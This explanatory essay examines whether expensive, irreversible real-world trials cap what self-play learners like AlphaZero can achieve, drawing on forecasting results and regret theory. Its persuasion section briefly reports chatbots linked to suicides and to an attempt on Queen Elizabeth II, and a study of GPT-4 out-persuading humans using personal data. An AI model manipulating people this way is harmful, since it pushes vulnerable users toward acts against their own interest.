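# Whether costly, irreversible experiments limit what search-based learners can achieve

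## Self-play, search and the argument that they cannot be repeated outside games

A search-based learner is a computer program that improves by trying many options, scoring the results and learning from the scores. Most of the famous ones also look ahead before they act. The best known is AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind announced in December 2017. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and the East Asian board game Go, but no examples of good play. It then played millions of games against copies of itself, a method called self-play, and within hours it was beating the strongest chess and shogi programs of the time.

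People disagree about how widely this method applies. If a program can go from random moves to the best chess in the world in less than a day, a similar program might learn to choose cancer treatments, design rockets or trade shares equally well. The standard objection is that a lost game of chess does no harm and the next one can start at once, whereas a failed treatment may kill the patient and a failed launch destroys the rocket. A trial is one attempt with an observed outcome to learn from, such as a game played, a patient treated or a prototype tested. According to the objection, AlphaZero needed far more trials than medicine, engineering or finance will ever allow.

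The two halves of the method, search and self-play, both date from the 1950s. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, traces the first to a 1952 paper in which Alan Turing proposed combining a search function, which plays out possible continuations, with an evaluation function, which scores each resulting position. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way, with an evaluation function designed largely by people. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel used self-play for checkers in the 1950s, and Gerald Tesauro, also of IBM, used it in the 1990s for a backgammon program that reached expert level.

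Programs took longer to master Go. They had been at strong amateur level for years when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo had learned from positions in tens of thousands of human games. Its October 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and beat that version of AlphaGo 100–0. AlphaZero uses the same approach without the parts specific to Go.

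### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a board position and returns a list of probabilities, **p**, with one for each possible move, and a single number, *v*, between −1 and +1, which estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. The parameters are random at the start of training, so the outputs are useless at first.

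Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the search ran 800 simulated continuations before every move in training. Each simulation starts from the current position and works down a tree of possible replies. At every branch it selects a move that earlier simulations have seldom tried, that the network gives a high probability and that has led to positions with good estimates. The program then counts how often it took each first move. If 480 of the 800 simulations began with a particular knight move, that move gets a share of 0.6. These shares form a second list of probabilities, **π**.

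The program and its opponent both pick their moves from **π** until the game ends. The rules then determine the result, *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

Every position from the game now supplies two training targets. The network's estimate *v* should have been close to the result *z*, and its move probabilities **p** should have been close to the search's list **π**. Silver and colleagues combine the two in one quantity, which training makes as small as possible:

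$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate forecasts. If the network gave a position a value of *v* = 0.6, a probable win, the term is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the player won and (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56 if the player lost, so training changes the parameters much more in the second case. The middle term is smallest when **p** equals **π**, so if the network gave the knight move a probability of 0.1, training raises it towards 0.6. The last term keeps the parameters θ small, a common way to limit overfitting to particular games. The loop then repeats with the updated parameters.

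A program can improve by learning from its own output because the network combined with search plays better than the network alone. The search examines positions that would actually follow from a move, and when a simulation reaches the end of a game, the score comes from the rules rather than the network's estimate. Training moves the network's own choices towards those of this stronger player, so the next search starts from a better network. Game results also expose the network's errors, because a network that consistently misjudges some type of position will keep losing games from it.

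In training, AlphaZero also plays moves that it rates below the best. Its developers added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, and the program chose moves in proportion to their share of simulations, whereas in a match it would choose the move with the most. Some of these moves lose the game, but the program has no other way to find out that a move it rates low is good.

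The scale of the training matters most for the argument. Silver and colleagues report 44 million training games in 9 hours for chess, 24 million in 12 hours for shogi and 21 million in 34 hours for Go. The later, peer-reviewed *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018) gives 13 days for the Go training. In *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a message to a mailing list for Go programmers, Yamashita (2019) noticed that the number of Go games had also risen, to 140 million, and asked whether this was a typing error. The time it took to overtake the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol also changed, from 8 hours to 30, so a second, longer training run seems the likelier explanation.

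AlphaZero played more than 1,300 games of chess against itself per second during training. DeepMind ran these games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, so each game took a little under four seconds of one chip's time. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play the same 44 million games. AlphaZero first outperformed Stockfish, then the leading chess program, after 4 hours, or roughly 20 million games if the rate was steady. After training, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

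The number of games does not seem to be specific to DeepMind's set-up. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), an open reimplementation that Facebook's AI researchers released, also reports that a single training run for this family of programs takes millions of self-play games and days on thousands of chips.

AlphaZero is sparing only in how many positions it examines during a match. In chess it examines about 60 thousand a second, against roughly 60 million for Stockfish (DeepMind, 2018). It can play well with so few because its network picks out the promising ones, which it learned to do from those 44 million games.

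### What the loop consumes

The loop needs an exact simulator, a program that stands in for the environment and returns the outcome of an action. For a board game, the rules are enough to build one. Silver and colleagues list "perfect knowledge of the game rules" among the few things they built in, and AlphaZero uses the rules to determine which position follows a move, recognise the end of a game and score it. At 800 simulations a move, a single game of 80 moves, counting both sides, takes 64,000 simulations. All of them are accurate, because a chess position in the computer matches one on a board in every respect that affects the result.

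Self-play with search also needs easy resets. After a defeat, the pieces go back to their starting squares and only what the system has learned carries over. The search needs resets even more than the training does, since it returns to the same position 800 times to try out continuations. A doctor cannot return a patient to the moment before a drug was given to see what a different drug would have done.

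Self-play needs outcomes that come quickly and leave no room for dispute. A training game of chess ended within seconds or minutes, and the program declared a draw if the game passed a maximum length. Few human undertakings have results that are so quick and clear. *Quanta Magazine* gave the example of a self-driving car, whose goal has to combine prompt arrival, obedience to the law and a proper weight on human life. Somebody has to choose how to combine them, and if they choose badly, hard training makes the learner good at the wrong task.

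Finally, the loop relies on unlimited repetition. Self-play provides this because the program supplies its own opponent, which improves exactly as fast as the program does. Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, told *Quanta Magazine* that whatever small thing such a program discovers, its opponent immediately uses against it. In chess the opponent is the only difficult part of the environment, and a copy of the program can fill that role, but it can't stand in for a patient, an engine or a stock market.

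Self-play can work without perfect information, although people often list that as a requirement. In chess, both players see the whole board. Poker players hide their cards, but in January 2017 the program Libratus, which also learned by playing against itself, finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days of play. As with chess, a computer can play and score as many hands of poker as anyone likes.

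The table compares one training game of chess with a trial in three other fields. The entries describe typical cases, and most have exceptions.

| | Chess (self-play) | Drug treatment | Rocket design | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One trial** | One game | Treating one patient and observing the result | Building and launching one prototype | Opening and closing one position |
| **Cost** | About four seconds of a chip's time | Drug, staff, monitoring, and a risk to the patient's health | A whole vehicle and the work of building it | Fees, plus the money at risk |
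| **Delay** | Seconds or minutes | Days for some effects, years for survival | Months or years to build, minutes to fly | A fraction of a second to several years |
| **Reversibility** | Complete, from any position | Partial at best; none after death or lasting damage | None for the vehicle, though engineers can change the next one | A trader can leave the position but not recover the loss |
| **Noise** | None in the score | High: patients differ, and some recover without treatment | Low on whether it flew, higher on why it failed | Very high: luck swamps skill in a single trade |
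| **Repeatability** | Unlimited | A limited supply of patients, each with one first treatment | A few launches per design | Many trades, but no market day comes twice and rivals adapt |

The three fields fall short of chess in different ways. A rocket launch is expensive and slow, but engineers learn a great deal from it. A trading firm can make thousands of trades a day at small cost, but each one gives very little information about whether the strategy is any good, and by the time the firm knows, the market may have changed. Drug treatment does badly on nearly every row.

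Running more experiments at once cannot make up for slow feedback. AlphaZero generated each new game with the latest version of its network, which earlier games had already improved, and in chess, training updated the parameters about 22 times a second. Suppose that a medical learner had 44 million willing patients and an outcome that takes a year to show. It could treat them all at once and learn a lot, but ten rounds of improvement would take ten years.

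### The argument step by step

The people who make this argument usually state it in passing. Set out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs such as AlphaZero reached superhuman play, better than that of any human, by learning from vast numbers of accurate trials.
2. In fields such as medicine, engineering and finance, nobody can run accurate trials in such numbers, because the trials cost too much, take too long, do damage that cannot be undone or give results that are too noisy.
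3. Nothing else supplies what the trials supplied.
4. So search-based learners will not reach comparable superhuman performance in those fields.

Premise 1 is a historical claim with two conditions, the number of trials and their accuracy. Chess allows any number of accurate trials. Elsewhere a learner may have to choose, for example between any number of inaccurate trials in a rough simulator and a small number of real ones in a hospital.

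Premise 2 combines several obstacles, and answering one may not answer the others. Cheap prototypes would weaken the premise for rockets but not for medicine, where it is also a problem that patients differ and some harms are permanent.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Without it, the other two premises show only that nobody can repeat AlphaZero's own method outside games, and another method might work. Opponents have proposed three. A learner might practise in a simulator of the real environment, learn from records of what people have already done, or learn much more from each real trial than AlphaZero learned from each game. The argument succeeds only if all three fail, or at least fall well short, even when a learner combines them.

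### Who makes the argument, and in what form

*Quanta Magazine* published an early version of this argument in February 2018, two months after the AlphaZero preprint, and updated it that December. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley who worked on robot arms, said that all the celebrated results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". She thought tasks that depend on the details of touch, such as screwing on a bottle cap or performing surgery, would also require real experience. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Montreal, similarly distinguished a true model of an environment from one that a program has estimated from data. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington doubted that the ideas in AlphaZero would generalise readily, and called games "a very, very unusual thing".

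The article's conclusion is milder than step 4. It describes self-play as not so useful for problems that are hard to simulate, and leaves open how far the techniques will go. It also suggests that they might suit protein folding, a scientific problem where chemists know the rules roughly well enough to calculate particular cases and the difficulty lies in the number of possible shapes. The argument can therefore fail outside games, but only where the rules are known and a computer can apply them.

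Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, goes further in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, which corrects an earlier essay of his. He had first argued that chess is special because it is deterministic and has no hidden information, which lets a computer look many moves ahead. Readers replied that programs like AlphaZero do more than calculate. One of them, Isaac King, argued that the real world also follows fairly simple rules, those of physics, so a program could simulate it and train on the results. Lee answers that a good simulator takes a lot of real-world data to build, so an AI system would have to gather that data by the same slow methods as everybody else.

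This defends premise 3 against one rival source of experience. Lee also has a vivid example for premise 2, a government that wants an AI to plan an invasion of Taiwan but cannot carry out practice invasions first. He is attacking the strong claim that self-play in simulated worlds will quickly take AI far beyond human ability. He does not say that AI is useless for such work, and he expects it may well help engineers build better rocket simulators.

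Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor make the point in terms of speed. Narayanan presented their new paper, "AI as Normal Technology", at Harvard in April 2025, according to the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of the talk, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In slides for another presentation, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes that "adoption puts a speed limit on innovation". He argues that AI has already learned what it could from the internet and must now learn by doing, so people have to put it to use first. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades.

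The slides also distinguish between types of human limits. Humans are limited at chess by how much they can compute, so a faster machine can surpass them. In medical research they are limited by a lack of knowledge, which faster computing does not by itself provide. Narayanan's thesis is that "most tasks aren't like chess". This is closer to step 4 than the remark about speed is, because it concerns how far performance can rise above the human level as well as how long that takes.

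Narayanan explains more of the mechanism in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress. Cotra summarises his view as two separate delays: developers have to wait for an AI system to meet real failures it can learn from, and people may not want to be the guinea pigs in the meantime. Narayanan accepts most of this and adds that the harm an error does is a separate factor from how hard the data are to collect. He thinks this explains why AI tools that write research reports were proving more useful than agents that shop for users, since a weak report wastes some reading time while a wrong purchase wastes money.

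Cotra asked Narayanan about systems that train mostly on games, code and other simulated domains and then transfer the skill to fields where data are hard to get. He replied that significant generalisation from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would be "very much a point against the speed limit thesis".

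## What "cap" and "superhuman" mean in this argument

Step 4 of the argument is that search-based learners will not reach comparable superhuman performance outside games. This could mean that there is a limit on how fast they can improve, as in Narayanan's speed limit on AI, that their performance will stop rising at some level, or only that AlphaZero's own recipe won't work outside games. Evidence against one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence against the others.

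### Ceiling, rate limit and method bar

A ceiling is a level of performance that a learner cannot pass, however long it keeps learning. A rate limit restricts how fast performance can rise, but not how high it can go. A method bar rules out one way of learning, here self-play or other trial and error from scratch, but leaves other ways open.

Suppose a program chooses the dose of a drug for each new patient, and its score is the share of patients who get the right dose. If the drug is a mild painkiller that works within an hour, wrong doses within a safe range do no lasting harm. The program can start with random doses in that range, and a large hospital chain gives it thousands of trials a day. But some patients respond differently from one day to the next for reasons no test detects, so even the best possible rule is right only 80% of the time. The program reaches 80% within weeks and stays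 there, so it faces a ceiling but no significant rate limit and no method bar.

Another example is a harmless drug that strengthens bones. A blood test contains all the information needed to set the dose, but nobody yet knows how to interpret it, and the effect of a dose takes a year to show. The program can again start from nothing and eventually get every dose right, so it has no ceiling, but it faces a rate limit because it receives only one round of feedback a year.

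A blood thinner is different again, because too much causes bleeding and too little lets a clot form. No hospital would let a program hand out random doses to see what happens. Suppose, though, that hospitals hold records of 200,000 past patients, and that the records are good enough to show the right dose for almost anyone. The program could work out the best rule in an afternoon. Learning from nothing is out of the question, yet performance is neither slow to rise nor capped. (Whether real records are ever that good is a separate matter, which concerns learning from past data.)

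Most real drugs involve more than one of these problems, and people who make the argument also combine them. Finn's remark about settings that a computer can simulate perfectly amounts to a method bar. Narayanan and Kapoor's general thesis is closest to a rate limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to their essay, they expect slow change "not because capabilities will hit a wall" but because AI's effects on the world will be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly. They also say that many limits on AI lie outside the systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Their thesis is a rate limit on effects, which is weaker than a rate limit on performance.

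That is not enough to support step 4. A method bar supports it only if the other methods fail too, which is premise 3. A rate limit supports it for a while, and someone planning for the next ten years may as well treat a tight enough one as a ceiling. Only a ceiling supports step 4 indefinitely, and even then it matters how high the ceiling is compared with what people can do.

### Better than people, or close to perfect

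"Superhuman" here can mean better than the best people who have the same evidence, or close to the best performance possible. AlphaZero was superhuman in the first sense, because it played chess far better than any person. It still lost a few games to Stockfish, so it was some way from perfect play.

The distinction matters because human doctors, engineers and traders face the same shortage of trials. A doctor who starts twenty patients a week on some treatment sees about 1,000 a year and perhaps 35,000 in a career, spread over many illnesses. Nearly everything else the doctor knows comes from textbooks and published trials, which a program can also read. The shortage lowers human performance too, so an AI system could be superhuman in the first sense by making better use of the same limited evidence. Premise 2 gives no reason to think that it can't.

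This is a good reply to anyone who argues straight from "few trials" to "no better than humans", but it does not show that AI will win. AlphaZero played almost 900 times as many games as a professional who has played 50,000, so its success is weak evidence of who would win if both sides had played the same number.

The reply also has a limit, because the shortage of trials that holds people back may hold back every learner, leaving little for a better reasoner to gain. How much it can gain depends on the headroom, the gap between the best human performance and the best that the available evidence allows.

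### How much room is left

Forecasting gives a way to put numbers on headroom. A forecaster gives a probability *f* that some event will happen, and the outcome *o* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average of (*f* − *o*)², so lower is better. If the event has probability *p* given all the available evidence, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f - o)^2\right] = (f - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

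The first term is the forecaster's own error, which skill can reduce to zero. The second is the irreducible error, which remains even if the forecaster uses the evidence perfectly.

On questions where *p* is 0.7, someone who always answers 50% has an expected score of 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. A good forecaster who says 60% has an expected score of 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22. The best possible forecaster, human or machine, has an expected score of 0.21, which no amount of computing can improve. The good forecaster has therefore already made three quarters of the possible improvement over guessing, and only 0.01 remains.

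New evidence can change this limit. Suppose better polls show that half of these questions really have a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.5. The irreducible error falls to the average of 0.09 and 0.25, which is 0.17. So the limit depends on the available evidence, and a ceiling caused by scarce evidence moves when somebody gathers more. Gathering more takes trials, so the rate limit applies again.

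Narayanan and Kapoor think that headroom is small in much of what people care about. They expect few real-world mental tasks in which human limitations matter as much as slowness does in chess. In many other tasks, they think, the irreducible error is high and people are already near it. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They mean teams of people in particular, especially teams with simple automated tools.

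Their reason is that forecasting, unlike chess, has a simple computational structure. They think a trained team with good data and modest tools can already extract almost all the information in the evidence.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, answered that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded people for accurate probabilities, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had ended up at the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this misses their point, because they don't think of human ability as biological. In their view, people forecast well because of training, data and tools, including AI tools, and all of these improve. They also don't treat irreducible error as fixed, since better polling lowers it.

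I don't think either side settles the matter this way. Alexander's argument makes it likely that some gap exists between people and the best possible forecaster, but it doesn't show how large the gap is. In the example above it was 0.01. The rejoinder is right that a better poll helps both sides. But if people may use any AI they like and the result still counts as human performance, AI can never outperform people at anything. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of the original essay, makes this objection and cites chess as an example. Garry Kasparov argued for about two decades that a person working with a computer beat the strongest computer alone, but by around 2013 the person no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess the human partner can now hardly do better than defer to the machine.

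So it seems fair to say that their prediction fails if an AI system beats a trained team with only simple tools, and fails badly if a team with the best AI tools does no better than the AI alone.

The critique also questions whether people can judge how near the limit they are. In protein structure prediction, by its figures, humans had plateaued at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's program AlphaFold reached about 90%. The plateau reflected human limits, not chance. This is a fair warning, but a protein's shape depends mostly on its sequence, so there was an answer to find, whereas the outcome of an election two months away may not be determined yet.

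### What happened in forecasting in 2026

Geopolitical forecasting is a useful case because each event happens once and nobody has an exact simulator of world politics, which rules out self-play. If AI systems still match or outperform the best human forecasters, then the lack of self-play limits which methods they can use but does not hold down their performance.

In February, the online forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that AI models were still not better than its professional forecasters and projected that they might pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI system won the platform's seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. Questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American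 state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. The entrants whose forecasts stayed closest to the truth for longest scored the most points. Jeffrey Liang built the winning program in what he estimates was less than 150 hours, for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

This is striking but weak evidence against the prediction. The Cup is the platform's most popular tournament for people, according to *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* (2026), and bots may enter but cannot win prizes. The people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and they compete as individuals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had trained teams in mind. Many of the questions are not geopolitical. The scoring rule rewards being right early and staying right, which favours a program that can check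 the news at any hour, and slowness is the only human weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor concede. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an article in the newsletter Telling the Future by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such wins to "exhibition results", as opposed to strict head-to-head contests.

Metaculus also runs a head-to-head contest that comes much closer to what the prediction describes. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus picks for their track records, and the ten best bots answer the same questions as teams. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. If the professionals said 80%, the bots said 70%, and the event happened, the bots score about −13. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. *FutureEval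 Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the whole series. The third column converts each average score into the typical ratio of the bots' probability for the true outcome to the professionals'. This conversion is only approximate, because some questions ask for a number instead of a yes or no.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the true outcome | Professionals clearly ahead? |
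|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | about 11% lower | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | about 9% lower | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | about 16% lower | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | about 18% lower | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | about 1% lower | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about 0.3% lower | No |

In summer 2026, the season of the Cup win, the professionals were still ahead, but by so little that luck alone would usually produce a gap at least that large (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten individual places, down from nine the season before. The bots in this comparison were a select group, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

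Strictly read, the prediction survives this test, since the AI systems matched a trained human team but did not outperform it. The table gives less support to the reasoning behind the prediction, because a human lead that looked stable in 2025 was gone a year later. If the professionals are close to the irreducible error, the bots' score should now level off near zero. If it climbs well above zero while both teams can read the same news, there was still room to improve on the professionals' forecasts. The change from spring to summer is too small to favour either outcome (p = 0.784).

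A second test supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. The institute generates some ForecastBench questions automatically from data series, such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict, and takes others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, did not differ significantly from the superforecasters overall (p = 0.41). On the market questions it ranked above their median forecast, which no AI system had done before. On the data questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in a preliminary table. Earlier in 2026, the critique of Narayanan and Kapoor cited the institute's projection that parity would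 come in mid-2027.

The institute itself says the results fit parity better than outperformance. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable over time. It plans a new round for autumn 2026. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, objects to the old baseline and also says that the AI systems are anchored to market prices, so they follow the market even when it overreacts to news. Its example is a question about the US Federal Reserve on which the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. The company has a commercial interest here and admits that its own comparison, from client work, is a small sample. It also cites Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin", which was true in mid-2025 but not in 2026. Still,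 anchoring matters for headroom, because the score of a system that starts from a price set largely by human bettors does not show how well it would do without their judgment.

Trading profits would be better evidence of headroom, because a forecaster has to beat the price to make money. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Alexander relies partly on what founders told him. One said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. The *Hindustan Times* puts the Kalshi figure at $1.94 million, the sixth-best return in the market's history. That is weak evidence of skill, because some of Kalshi's very large number of accounts would do extremely well by luck. The start-up FutureSearch reports a 6% gain since June on a $100,000 portfolio, which is probably closer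 to what a real edge would produce.

Even a real advantage over the market may not last. In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan doubted whether "running a successful company" is a capability that an AI could have, because success means outperforming competitors, who can use the same AI. Cotra agreed that such abilities are relative to the competition, but pointed out that people might still have to let AI make the decisions to keep up. Similarly, once most traders use similar AI systems, each trader's advantage shrinks, though a person without such a system does worse than before. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes a founder of Preseen who expects AI systems to dominate the prediction markets soon, leaving little profit for small investors.

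Cost and speed also matter. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Even if there were no room to improve on their accuracy, AI forecasters would still cost far less, and a company could ask thousands of questions that nobody would have paid a team to answer.

### What the forecasting results mean for the argument

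These systems reached the level of the best people without anything like AlphaZero's training. They use large language models to read and weigh the news much as a human forecaster does, but faster and from more sources. Developers can also do something like resetting a chess game. They can give a bot only the information available on some past date, have it forecast an event that has since happened, change its instructions and try again. This wouldn't work with human forecasters, because they can't forget how an election turned out. But every replay has the same outcome, so a thousand runs of one question are not a thousand independent trials, and a developer who keeps tuning a bot on old questions will eventually be fitting it mostly to chance.

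So there is no sign of a ceiling below the best human level in short-term forecasting, though there could be one just above it. Top humans and top bots may have scored similarly because both are close to the limit of what anyone can know, or because the bots happened to be passing the human level in 2026. The Cup's questions resolved within about four months, and a forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the *Hindustan Times* that he thinks human judgment still has an edge over periods of years. Weather can be predicted about 15 days ahead, but few people have measured how far ahead politics can be predicted.

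Parity on such questions is also weaker evidence about medicine or engineering than it might seem. A forecaster in the Cup predicts events that the forecast doesn't affect. Someone choosing a dose needs to know what will happen *if* the patient gets 5 milligrams and *if* the patient gets 10. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions like these about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and these experts were working on a better measure. He adds that even a good conditional forecast may not answer the causal question that a decision-maker has in mind. A search-based learner needs to answer that causal question, because it compares actions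 by their consequences.

### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is harder to match to the prediction. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says the prediction is already false, citing a controlled 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. But Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not beat trained people at getting someone to act against their own interest, and changing someone's opinion in a debate doesn't require that person to do so. Their essay had already criticised tests of this sort. Even where an experiment asked people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, they objected that people often give to charity willingly. By that standard, an AI that raised far more money than professional fundraisers would still not refute the prediction, although it would be hard to maintain that humans are near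 the limit of persuasion.

The critique also mentions suicides that people have linked to chatbots, and a man who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II after conversations with one. These acts were plainly against self-interest, but they are poor evidence for the comparison, since nobody knows what the same people would have done without the chatbot or whether a skilled human manipulator would have had more success.

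In a proper test, trained people and AI systems would each try to talk volunteers into something that would really harm them, and researchers would compare the results. No ethics committee would approve it. Researchers can raise the stakes a little, with small sums of money or an hour of someone's time, but the closer an experiment gets to testing what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, the less likely it is to be approved.

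## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Premise 2 lists cost and irreversible damage together, but they limit a learner in different ways. Cost limits how many trials a learner can run, and a bigger budget buys more of them. A day in a wind tunnel is expensive, but the engineers can come back the next day and test another wing. An irreversible mistake may make further trials impossible whatever the budget. The wrong pill may cost a few pence and kill the patient. Similarly, an ethics committee that refuses to approve a persuasion experiment objects to the harm rather than the cost.

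### The Heaven or Hell problem

Suppose a learner must press one of two buttons, once. One leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and the other to "hell", a reward of 0 at every step. In World A the left button leads to heaven, and in World B the right one does. The learner has no information about which world it is in. Marcus Hutter published this example in 2005. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) restates it, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

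Theorists usually measure failure by regret, the reward that a learner loses compared with someone who knew the world and acted as well as possible in it. For a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) in a world μ, over *T* steps,

$$R_T(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*. The first term is what the best policy for that world would earn on average, and the second is what the learner earns.

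Suppose the learner presses the left button with probability *p*. In World A it goes to hell with probability 1 − *p* and loses all *T* rewards, so its expected regret is (1 − *p*)*T*. In World B its expected regret is *pT*. The two add up to *T*, so the larger is at least *T*/2. The learner minimizes its worst-case expected regret by tossing a fair coin, which gives *T*/2 in both worlds.

If the learner could press again, it could try the left button and switch if the reward was 0. It would lose at most one step's reward, so its average regret per step would shrink towards zero as *T* grew. Theorists call a problem learnable when some algorithm guarantees this. In Heaven or Hell, average regret stays at one half as *T* grows, so Leike concludes that the general problem of learning from rewards in an unknown world is not learnable.

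More computing power doesn't help, because the missing fact is where each button leads, and no amount of search will supply it.

Having a safe option doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose an established treatment gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, and a new one gives either 1 forever or 0 forever, with no way to switch back. Over *T* steps, a learner that tries the new treatment with probability *q* has an expected regret of (1 − *q*)*T*/2 if the treatment is good and *qT*/2 if it is bad, so the larger of the two is at least *T*/4. A learner that avoids the risk may miss the better option. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

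A person who knew nothing about the buttons would do no better than a machine. People survive most dangerous activities because they start with some relevant knowledge.

### How the standard guarantees avoid the problem

Theorists have nevertheless proved many guarantees of low regret. Plaut and colleagues point out that all earlier guarantees rely on assumptions that rule out Heaven or Hell or give the learner extra help.

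The most common assumption is that somebody resets the learner. Training then consists of episodes, like games of chess, and a disaster affects only the episode in which it happens. Another common assumption is that every error is recoverable. *A Bit of Freedom Goes a Long Way* (2025) cites a regret bound for "weakly communicating" environments, where, roughly, a learner can always return to any part of the environment it may need. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves a related result for "ergodic" environments, in which some policy visits every state again and again.

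Leike defines recoverability exactly by comparing two learners. One follows the worst possible policy until some date and then switches to the best one, while the other follows the best policy throughout. An environment is recoverable if the gap between their expected future rewards shrinks to zero as the date of the switch moves later. Leike proves that in a recoverable environment, if the learner discounts future rewards suitably, a policy that eventually acts optimally also has low average regret. Heaven or Hell is not recoverable because the gap never shrinks.

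A subtler way around the problem is to count regret only from the present state. A learner in hell then has no further regret, because no learner could do better there. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that makes regret grow in proportion to *T* once the learner enters it. She notes that a learner can fall into a trap and still score well if its regret in later episodes is counted from inside the trap. She adds that algorithms with this kind of guarantee for a broad enough class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

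Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved something similar for learners that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally, from wherever they are, in any world that a computer could in principle simulate. Such a learner has to keep trying everything. Suppose it tried some action a thousand times and then gave it up for good. In some possible world that matches everything it has seen, the next try would lead to the maximum reward forever. The learner would fail in that world, which would break the guarantee.

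Suppose one of the things the learner keeps trying has a 1% chance of destroying it each time. It has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 tries, and that chance goes to zero as the tries continue. The only other possibility is that the learner becomes "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer do anything that would destroy it. The theorem assumes that the real world contains no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever, but the known learners of this type are destroyed or incapacitated even without that assumption.

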